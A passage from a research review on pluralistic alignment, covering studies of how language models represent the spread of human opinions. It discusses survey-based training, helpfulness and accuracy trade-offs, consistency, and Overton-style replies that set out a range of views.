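Vocabulary and style are harder to categorize, so Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared whole texts in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. The texts came from three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They converted each text into an embedding and counted a human text as covered if at least one model output was close enough to it. For comparison, they calculated how many of the same human texts were covered by a second, equally large sample of human writing.

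The five open models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of human texts covered.

| Source of the texts | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Second human sample | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |

The gap between the models and people was largest for the most unusual human texts. When the outputs of several models were combined, each additional model added less coverage, and the combined set still covered less than the human sample despite containing more texts. Systems that use several models to obtain several perspectives may therefore gain less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

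Fan fiction comes closest to a strand of thought, because its writers form a community with its own conventions. The passages that one version of Qwen2.5-7B covered more often included familiar characters and places from the books, while those it missed more often included characters from other fictional worlds and fragmentary sentences. Yang and colleagues warn that part of this difference may arise because the human texts included excerpts, while the models wrote complete short stories.

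The coverage figures may also overstate how much human writing the models cover. Human and model judges found a covered fan fiction passage clearly similar in style to the nearest model text 43% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs of human texts. None of the three tasks asked for opinions, so the study can't show whether political or religious writing has the same gap.

### Dissent within a tradition

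Catholics disagree with one another about contraception, and conservatives disagree about free trade. A model that represents each tradition by its best-known position would be wrong about many members and would give outsiders the impression that the tradition has no internal debate.

None of the published results described here shows that any method preserves dissent within a country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani identified four works that tested how well models cover the range of viewpoints, and all four used a general population. They found no work that met their criteria for testing coverage within a country or subgroup.

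The evidence on whether minority views survive is indirect. Tan and colleagues distinguished Malay Muslims from Indian Muslims, but this separates Muslims by ethnicity rather than belief, and the models learned only each group's most common answer. Demographic Pluralism, the system from Wu, Chen and colleagues, writes several perspectives for every group and was more accurate with several than with one, but that doesn't show whether the perspectives correspond to disagreements that members would recognize. Mahbub and colleagues' method looks for answers that fit together, so it could even filter out dissenters.

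### Which methods protect a minority

Among methods for preserving rare survey answers, training on the measured share of every answer has the strongest case. The survey shows how common each answer is, and the usual loss heavily penalizes a model for giving a rare one almost no probability. But researchers have mostly reported average distances between the model's answer shares and the survey's, which don't show how often a view held by 4% of people survives. This training also doesn't preserve people's reasons for their views, because surveys with fixed options don't record them.

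Mixtures of personas or community models can guarantee a group some influence, but personas that reduce the group to one typical view remove the disagreement within it. Separate reward models for each group have a similar limit. The max-min rule, for instance, protects the worst-off group whatever its size, but that group's reward model still mostly reflects its majority. A model that states a distribution of views can include rare positions that sampling would almost never produce, though it may also leave them out.

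On their own, changes to the preference objective or to decoding protect minority views least. They can only change how often a model gives answers that are already among the candidates or that it already assigns some probability, and truncation removes the rarest answers first. Negatively correlated sampling helps supply the missing candidates, so it would be sensible to combine it with an objective that preserves the share of raters who favor each answer.

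Prompts that supply or request different values, as in the work of Russo and Zhang and their colleagues, have produced the most promising results for strands of thought. But these results concern broad values, and neither method has been compared with survey training on the same questions.

### A test with members of several traditions

A direct test would need people's own words as well as their answers:

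1. Recruit about 950 members of each of several religious, political and moral traditions, and divide each sample randomly in half.
2. Ask everyone the same contested questions, and have them write their position and their reasons without seeing any suggestions from a model.
3. Ask members of each tradition, including known dissenters, to group the answers by position and by line of reasoning. Keep a record of where they disagree about the groups.
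4. Give every method the first half of the data and the same base model. Have each resulting system write as many answers as there are people in the second half.
5. Compare the systems' answers with the second half, and use the first half's answers as the human benchmark.

With about 475 people in each half, the standard error for a view held by 5% of people would be one percentage point. The researchers would report the shares of all views below 10% separately. They would also report coverage, the proportion of human lines of reasoning that a system expresses, and validity, the proportion of the system's lines of reasoning that people in the tradition hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using both measures, because a system judged on coverage alone could raise its score by inventing views.

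A system that matched the human benchmark's shares of rare positions but covered fewer rare lines of reasoning would preserve the minority's answers but not all of its reasoning. People would have to do at least part of the scoring, because an automated judge could count several versions of one argument as different views. In *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 topics, language models tended to overestimate how many distinct opinions a passage contained.

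## What these methods cost in helpfulness and accuracy

A model that matches public opinion well can still be worse for its users. It may lose general knowledge, write badly, become less safe, repeat popular errors or take far more computation to run. These problems have different causes, and a single helpfulness score doesn't show which has occurred. The score can also fall when nothing is wrong with the answers.

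### Helpfulness scores can penalize minority answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and two models write equally well. One always gives A, and the other gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. When raters compare the models side by side, the second model ties when it gives A and wins 40% of the votes when it gives B. Its win rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%, so a leaderboard would rank it as less helpful.

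Part of this loss is real, because the second model gives people the answer they prefer less often on average. But the ranking doesn't show that 40% of people never get their preferred answer from the first model.

Automated scoring has a similar problem, because a language model used as a judge often picks a winner even when human raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found clear disagreement among individual raters on 39% of the response pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then had a language model judge the pairs. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on the better response and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%.

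The judge also gave higher scores to responses that covered several readings of an unclear request (8.48 out of 10 on average) than to responses that asked the user for clarification (6.94). Automated scoring might therefore reward a model that sets out several views and penalize one that samples a minority view.

Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring general ability only on prompts where people agree. A developer could then use contested prompts to test separately how well the answers represent people's views.

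### What opinion training did to one small model

Jo's workshop paper provides the most direct test of side effects, using a single small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. Jo trained the model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions with the usual cross-entropy loss on the survey shares, used another 15% to choose the best version, and tested it on the last 15%. For comparison, Jo also adjusted the original model's temperature, either once for all questions or separately for each one.

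| Version of the model | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| One tuned temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| After training, on the training questions | 0.12 |
| After training, on the test questions | 0.13 |

On new questions, the trained model matched the survey answers almost as well as picking the best temperature for each question did, and it didn't need those answers beforehand. Training on one subject also nearly always improved the match on others. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions.

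Jo tested general knowledge with MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with one correct answer. After survey training, scores fell in almost all of the 15 randomly chosen subjects shown in the paper, and the model spread its probability more evenly over the options. Jo counted the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the more even spread can't explain the lower scores by itself. Training must also have changed which letter was most probable on some questions. Jo suspects that training on answer letters interferes with other tasks that use them.

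The opposite happened when Jo trained the same model on short written answers from *Family Feud*. MMLU scores rose and the model became more confident, perhaps because the game's questions contain everyday knowledge. The match with human answers improved modestly, as the total variation distance on new questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67.

However, this training damaged the model's writing. It cut off about one in three short stories and consistently gave the setup of a joke without the punchline. Its responses also became generally shorter, probably because it had learned from the training examples to stop after a few words. The original model mostly told one type of joke, while the trained model produced a wider range of unfinished ones, so a measure of variety alone could have shown an improvement.

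Jo read 100 responses to each of eight prompts for general trends and found that the survey-trained model still wrote normal stories and jokes. Jo also saw no clear change in its written answers about the death penalty and universal healthcare. This is reassuring about its writing, but it suggests that the better match on answer letters did not carry over to opinions in prose.

These results show that side effects can be good or bad, so developers have to test for them. They don't show how large the effects would be in a bigger model, or whether mixing ordinary assistant conversations into the training would prevent them. Other methods also have mixed effects on writing. Spectrum Tuning increases variety but makes outputs somewhat less valid, and Diverse Preference Optimization lowers quality when its settings favor variety too strongly.

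### Whose ratings a model learns from

Developers can also change a model's behavior by changing who rates its responses and how they combine the ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

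Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. Participants aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than younger participants, so helpfulness scores depend on who gives them. These percentages come from an ordinal regression and probably describe odds, not differences in average ratings.

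The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different selections of the ratings, and used GPT-4o-mini to score their answers. Training on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than training on men's (a difference of 0.035). Answers were slightly more emotionally aware after training on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants (0.049), and from White rather than Black participants (0.046). Training on ratings from a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a choice between two options.

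The largest differences came from how the researchers handled disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but their table also supports other explanations. Keeping every rating gives the model more data than keeping one per response, and the researchers don't appear to have corrected for this. Requiring all raters to agree leaves only about 15% of the responses. Averaging the ratings removes the disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them all. The benefit may therefore come from reducing random error and recording how strongly people felt, not from protecting minority views.

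It's also unclear whether the less toxic models became less helpful. The researchers scored the trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness but not for helpfulness, so some models could have become less toxic by becoming evasive. The researchers also had each model give only its most probable answer, so the study shows whose judgments shape that answer but doesn't test what happens when a model gives a range of answers.

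Sampling from the range of human views would be dangerous for some safety decisions. Suppose 90% of raters think a model should refuse a harmful request and 10% think it should help. A model that matched them would help one time in ten, and someone who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting help at least once. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues note that developers often choose a consistent policy for such cases, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse.

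### A model that matches a population repeats its mistakes

Matching a population's views also makes a model less accurate on factual questions, and better training can't fix this. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives an example based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% believe the Earth is round, 10% believe it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that matched these shares perfectly would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. On any factual question, its accuracy would equal the share of the population that knows the answer.

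Matching reduces accuracy even when nobody holds a false belief. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always predicts heads is right 70% of the time. Someone who predicts heads in 70% of cases and tails in 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Wagner and Abend therefore argue that mode collapse may be the best behavior when a prompt asks for a prediction.

They prefer a model that reports the distribution of views instead of sampling from it. Such a model can tell every user that the Earth is round and that a minority of Americans believe otherwise, which preserves information about the minority view without asserting it. This only works if the reported shares are accurate.

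The same problem arises when a model states what share of people hold each position, a program draws one position according to those shares, and the model writes an answer from it. For a question about the shape of the Earth, this procedure would produce a false answer in one conversation out of ten. A developer who uses it therefore has to decide beforehand which questions should have a distribution of answers.

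### Deciding which questions are contested

Popularity alone can't determine which views a model should keep. In Wagner and Abend's example, about 10% of Americans believe the Earth is flat, while only 3.9% in the Pew survey opposed any increase in education spending. Any threshold low enough to keep the view on education spending would also keep the belief that the Earth is flat.

One option is to have a language model sort the questions. *FINEST* (2026) describes a prompt that removes questions if they ask for information or have a clear answer based on general morality or social norms. Removing requests for information is sensible, because explaining the difference between two terms doesn't need a range of opinions. Removing questions based on general morality is riskier, because a minority may reject what most people consider morally settled.

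*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a different standard for each kind of prompt. A question about what someone should do calls for a balanced answer, while a question with a false premise calls for a correction. If a user asks for an argument for one side, a response counts as neutral if it provides the argument, but not if it refuses. Presenting a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one also counts as a failure. The framework currently covers only the United States, and its developers don't claim that their definitions are the only or best ones.

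Wikipedia's policy relies on published sources, and *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) adapts it for language models. The model should present claims as opinions when reliable sources contradict each other, and state a claim as fact when nobody seriously disputes it. It should also reflect how much support each view has, so that a fringe view doesn't seem equal to a common one. These rules would work well for claims that the Earth is flat, but someone still has to decide which sources are reliable. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that editors don't always agree on this, and that current controversies are especially difficult.

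Other researchers leave more of the decision to people. *MODS* (2025), a system for summarizing debates, uses only questions that members of the debate community labeled as having equally valid opposing answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used national surveys and earlier research to choose 20 issues that divide Americans. They selected questions of value, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

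Predicted disagreement between raters is also a weak signal for finding contested questions automatically. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict when raters would disagree. On MultiPref, their method ranked a pair with strong disagreement above one without it 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the disagreement also had little to do with values. In a sample of disputed MultiPref pairs, 38% involved response length, including a pair of replies about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift.

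All of these proposals still require judgment about which questions are matters of opinion and which are matters of fact. A model that treats an opinion as a fact leaves out the views of people who disagree, and it can spread errors if it treats a fact as an opinion. Many questions involve both. How much priority education spending deserves is partly a question of values, but whether extra money improves students' results is a question for evidence. The safest approach is to preserve the spread of views on priorities while giving everyone the same account of the evidence.

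Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed each viewpoint, who judged it defensible and where those people disagreed. This would let outsiders see who chose the viewpoints and challenge particular decisions, though it wouldn't make the choice neutral.

### Computation depends on when the work happens

Training a model on survey shares takes extra computation up front but doesn't increase the computation needed for each answer. However, a new population or a change in opinion may require more data and another round of training. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) contrasts such methods with lightweight ones that need little or no additional data.

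Methods that need less preparation can need more computation per answer. To estimate a distribution, Modular Pluralism needs 12 model runs, half of them by its small community models, and a panel of 100 personas needs 100 runs. Multi-objective decoding with two models of the same size roughly doubles the computation.

Many applications can avoid most of this extra computation. If each user receives only one sampled view, the system can draw one persona according to its weight and run the model once. If the model states a distribution, a developer can save the shares for a common question and reuse them, so each later answer also needs only one run. Asking a model to write out many complete answers with probabilities takes more computation, and Wagner and Abend point out that it quickly becomes impractical for long texts such as stories.

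### Larger models and deployed products

The best evidence on large models comes from prompting rather than training. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate responses from five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT 5.4 wrote the balanced responses, which had a short paragraph for each side of an issue and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. On average, participants' approval was less than 10% lower for these responses than for responses that took their own side. The two sides' approval of the balanced responses differed by less than 5%.

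Setting out both sides therefore doesn't seem to lower approval much. However, each participant read only one response per issue, and approval doesn't measure accuracy or whether people would find such answers useful every day. The study also didn't test a model that gives different users different views.

None of the studies described here trains a large model on both opinion data and ordinary assistant data and then measures its knowledge, writing, safety and match with public opinion together. The closest evidence on such combined training is that Spectrum Tuning also worked when it started from an instruction-tuned model.

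None of them reports a deployed assistant trained to match a population's opinions, either. Companies do work on political neutrality, partly because the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025. Stray and colleagues cite internal neutrality tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which look for a liberal or conservative slant and don't use human ratings. An assistant with no measurable slant could still give every user the same answer, so passing these tests wouldn't show that it preserves the spread of views.

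## Consistency, and the choice between sampling one view and setting out the range

Someone who asks an assistant the same question twice usually expects the same answer. An assistant that samples from the range of human views will often break this expectation, and critics can fairly call it inconsistent. But the word covers three different properties, and sampling doesn't rule out all of them:

- The model takes the same position when someone repeats a question.
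- It takes the same position when someone rewords the question.
- Its answers to different questions fit together, so that one person could plausibly hold all of them.

### Repeated and reworded questions

A model that matches a population by sampling will, by design, vary its answers when asked the same question repeatedly. If it matches the public on education spending, it takes the same position twice in a row only about 41% of the time, which is how often two random adults agree. A developer could save the position sampled for each user and reuse it whenever that user asks again. The shares of each position across users would still match the public's, but each user would only ever see one position.

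Rewording is a fairer test of a sampling model. Single answers vary even when the wording stays the same, so a tester has to collect many answers to each wording and compare the two distributions. With 100 answers per wording on the education question, the distributions would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.08 by chance alone. A much larger gap means the wording affects the answers. Survey respondents react to wording too, so a model that simulates them should react about as much as they do. Most users would want an adviser's answers not to change with the wording at all.

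A collapsed model can lack a stable view even when it gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, because rewording the question can change the answer. GPT-4o often showed this pattern in Jang and colleagues' persona tests.

A change of position is also easier to accept when it has a reason. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) scores whether a model's revisions are principled, and describes how the result depends on the judge. A strict judge would accept only revisions that cite peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one would also accept lived experience or moral intuition. A change caused by a new random draw would meet neither standard, because nothing the user said prompted it.

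### Answers that fit together

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should spend more on schools and whether it should raise taxes to pay for this. Half of the population says yes to each question, and the people who say yes to one are exactly those who say yes to the other. A model that has learned both shares perfectly, but draws each answer independently, produces these combinations:

| Spend more? | Raise taxes? | Population | Independent draws |
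|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 50% | 25% |

Half of the simulated people hold a combination of views that no real person holds. The model's error on each question separately is zero, but the total variation distance between the two columns of combinations is 0.5. An analyst who trusted the simulation would conclude that a quarter of the public wants more spending without the taxes to fund it. In a conversation, the same model might argue for the spending and later against the tax.

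The problem grows with the number of questions. If n yes/no questions are perfectly linked in this way, only two of the 2ⁿ possible combinations exist, and independent draws produce one of them with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 6% for five questions and 0.2% for ten. Real opinions are less tightly linked, but the error can still be large. If 80% of people give matching answers to two evenly split questions, independent draws would match only 50% of the time, and the distance between the real and simulated distributions of combinations would be 0.3.

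One remedy is to draw the answers in sequence, using the rule

P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁) · P(y₂|y₁)

The model samples an answer about spending, then samples one about taxes conditioned on the first. In the example, a simulated person who wants more spending always accepts the tax.

The other remedy is to draw a whole respondent z and answer every question as that person:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ w_z · P(y₁|z) · … · P(yₙ|z)

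where w_z is the weight of respondent z. This works only if the description of z contains whatever links the answers. If z is "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" and such women are themselves divided between wanting both policies and wanting neither, separate draws recreate the original problem within the group. A description based on the person's earlier answers would work better, as would letting the model see the answers it has already given.

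Modeling whole respondents lets a developer estimate how many people would support a package of policies, or which compromise could win a majority. It also lets an assistant keep one coherent position throughout a conversation. However, it requires each respondent's full set of answers, because published tables of shares don't show whether two opinions are linked. Ten questions with four options each have over a million possible combinations of answers (4¹⁰). The Pew survey had 2,524 respondents, too few to measure how common each combination is, so a model must learn general patterns instead.

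Spectrum Tuning, which trains on several answers by the same person, and silicon sampling both partly achieve this. But most studies of training on survey shares score each question separately, so the model in the table would get a perfect score.

### Where sampling is the right choice

A researcher testing a questionnaire needs each simulated respondent to choose an answer, so balanced essays would be useless.

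Forecasts need frequencies too. Knowing that some people support a measure and others oppose it doesn't help predict a referendum, because this is equally true of a 51/49 split and a 96/4 split. For a single question, the model can state the shares without sampling individuals. Sampling individuals is necessary when they interact, as in a simulated town meeting about closing a school, where the outcome depends on who speaks and who changes their mind.

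Another argument for sampling is fairness across many users. Some requests leave room for only one position, such as a slogan or a short story in which a parent votes on a school budget. If a million people ask for that story, a collapsed model writes every parent voting the same way, while a model that matched the Pew shares would write about 39,000 parents who oppose any increase.

### What a single user sees

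The argument from fairness is weaker for ordinary questions. Suppose a million people ask whether the government should spend more on education, and the model samples a position for each. About 39,000 would read a case against any increase. They wouldn't learn from the reply that 96% of the public disagrees, or that the next user will probably read the opposite. They may take the reply for the model's considered view and act on it. The same holds for personal decisions, such as whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, where the advice would depend on a random number. Adding a note that other views exist would help a little, but users still wouldn't know what those views are.

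A reply that sets out the range of views avoids this, and the model can give the same reply every time. There is some evidence that post-training already moves models toward such replies. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They sampled each model five times per question and measured the share of word stems that two replies had in common.

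| Questions and model | Words per reply | Overlap between replies |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial, base | 37 | 0.17 |
| Controversial, chat | 412 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended, base | 149 | 0.11 |
| Open-ended, chat | 552 | 0.34 |

By this measure, the chat model is much less diverse. But when GPT-4 sorted the replies to the controversial questions by position, most of the base model's replies said yes or no, while the chat model's replies presented both sides much more often. On the open-ended questions, base-model replies that contained something missing from the chat model's reply tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

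This result is a good reason not to treat every fall in variety between samples as a loss of views, but it is weaker evidence that the chat model covers the views people hold. The experiment used one small model from 2023 and GPT-4 as the judge, and "both" is the widest range that a yes-or-no question allows. Some of the questions also have factual answers. For the one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, a reply that gives both sides isn't obviously better than one that says no.

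### Asking people whether a reply represents them

A stricter test lets people with different views judge the coverage. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built one called OvertonBench. They recruited about 1,200 Americans, with a mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party that matched the country's, and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Each participant took three questions and did the following for each:

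1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read replies from eight models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They marked whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers grouped participants who agreed with the same statements and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its replies cover, averaged over the questions.

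The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical reply left most viewpoints unrepresented. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, so a user who consulted all eight would have missed nearly a third of the viewpoints.

One possible reason is that models won't argue for some positions. *POW* (2025) audited which political positions language models would defend. Most models were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. The range of positions that Llama models would defend grew with successive versions, reaching about half of the political space tested.

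The ranking of models on OvertonBench is much less certain than the finding that scores are low. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on the 15 political questions, where o4-mini came first. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' pilot study of 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini also came first. Each question had about 60 participants, so the group holding a particular viewpoint can be tiny. About 5% of participants, or three people, held one viewpoint on gun control, and their average rating decides whether a reply covers that viewpoint.

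OvertonBench also gives reason to doubt that political neutrality tests measure coverage. A vague reply can seem neutral because it represents nobody's view. An earlier study of perceived slant ranked o4-mini as the second most slanted model, yet o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on a subset of the same questions. Across the replies, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between neutrality and coverage.

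Coverage can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's replies to a question into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell systematically once the user had revealed a belief, so a model that sets out the range of views can also fail the rewording test.

### Training a model to cover the range

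Developers can reward coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, started from a large set of social situations, each with a list of perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. After some supervised fine-tuning to teach the format, training works as follows:

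1. The model writes several replies to a prompt. Each has a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user.
2. A similarity model compares the listed perspectives with the reference ones and pairs them off. Two perspectives form a pair only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough.
3. Each reply earns up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it covers, up to 0.3 for the share of its own perspectives that are distinct, and up to 0.2 for following the format.
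4. Training makes replies that beat the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty.

Suppose the reference list has five perspectives on education spending, and a reply lists six. Four of the six match different perspectives on the reference list, so the reply's coverage is four fifths. Two of the six make the same point about teachers' pay, so five sixths of the reply's perspectives are distinct.

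Each part of the reward prevents a particular way of inflating the score. Without strict pairing, one vague sentence that reuses the question's wording can seem to match several references. Removing the pairing rule cut Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 54.6 to 39.4 on situations with five reference perspectives. Without the reward for distinct perspectives, replies kept getting longer during training, because a longer list has more chances to match a reference.

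With this reward, the pressure towards one best reply does less harm than in ordinary preference optimization, because a model that gives nearly the same reply every time can still show users a range of views if that reply contains several.

The table compares the trained models, which were not instructed to give several views, with models that were. The first two result columns use the researchers' own test, in which a separate model estimates how fully a reply expresses each reference perspective, from 0 to 100. The last two use an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of human raters.

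| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

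After training, even the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 on the paper's own test, but GPT-5.4, given only an instruction, beat all four trained models on OvertonBench. This is probably because the references in the first test came from the same dataset as the training material, so the models had learned which perspectives that dataset tends to list and how it phrases them. All four models also improved on OvertonBench, and those gains, though smaller, are the better guide to how the method works on new questions.

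Small differences between models mean little here because automated judges make errors. In the original study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that averaged the same person's ratings of the other seven replies. On the political questions, its predicted ratings gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, while the human ratings gave 0.23. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.013 over the trained Qwen3-8B is far smaller than that 0.10 gap.

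Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their reference perspectives may favor the values of majority groups. A model gets no credit for coverage when it expresses a view that is missing from the reference list.

### A list can hide how common each view is

Critics of the Overton approach object that listing views gives a fringe position the same standing as a common one. Four equally long paragraphs on education spending would suggest that the public is split evenly four ways, when one position has 54% support and another has 4%. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that a system shouldn't present or give weight to every preference people express.

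OvertonBench has a second score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. In the gun control example, participants held six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the most common one (61%) and the mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the ordinary measure and 0.66 on the weighted one. Each measure has a flaw as a training target. The ordinary one gives a view with three supporters as much weight as the majority's, and under the weighted one a model could omit four views held by a third of people in total and still score fairly well. Neither score reflects whether a reader could tell which views are common.

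The simplest solution is to include the shares in the reply. For the education question, a model could give the four shares from the Pew survey, then the main reasons for each position. The space for each position shouldn't be proportional to its share, since a 4% view would get only eight words of a 200-word reply, too few to explain it.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that the evidence a developer needs depends on the aim it claims. A reply that lists views with their shares therefore needs evidence about which views people hold and how many people hold each one. It could include every view but give the wrong percentages, or give percentages that are accurate for one poll's wording but miss a view the poll didn't offer.

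For most questions, nobody has run a suitable survey, so a model would have to estimate what share of people hold each view. A guess of "12%" looks more reliable than "a small minority", so a model should give a percentage only when it can name the survey, its date and its population. Otherwise, it should use a rough description.

The layout of the reply matters too. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests showing a model's varied outputs as distinct voices that the user can challenge. On education spending, this might be four short statements with a share next to each. Separate statements would avoid the summarizing step in which Modular Pluralism lost about half of its community models' comments. They would also be easier to check automatically than a summary. Nie and colleagues found that language models misread concessions, so a checker might mistake "opponents are right that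 schools waste money, but they still need more" for the opponents' view.

### Matching the form of the answer to its use

Defenders of these two forms of answer mostly have different uses in mind. Jo, who trains models to match survey shares, accepts that the other aims may be equally valuable in other settings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the Overton aim the most practically relevant for subjective questions with many legitimate answers. One assistant can serve all these uses if it chooses the form of answer by request. It can sample a single view for simulated respondents and for creative work that needs one position, state shares for forecasts, and set out a range of views for someone making up their mind.

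The choice is hardest when a user tells the model to stop listing views and say what it thinks. Drawing a position at random and presenting it as the model's own would be misleading, because the next user would get a different one. Always giving the majority's position would again collapse the range of views into one. A short reply can still be honest about disagreement, for example by saying that just over half of Americans in one survey called education spending a top priority and that most of the others thought it important but less urgent. If the user then wants an argument for one side, the model can ask which side.
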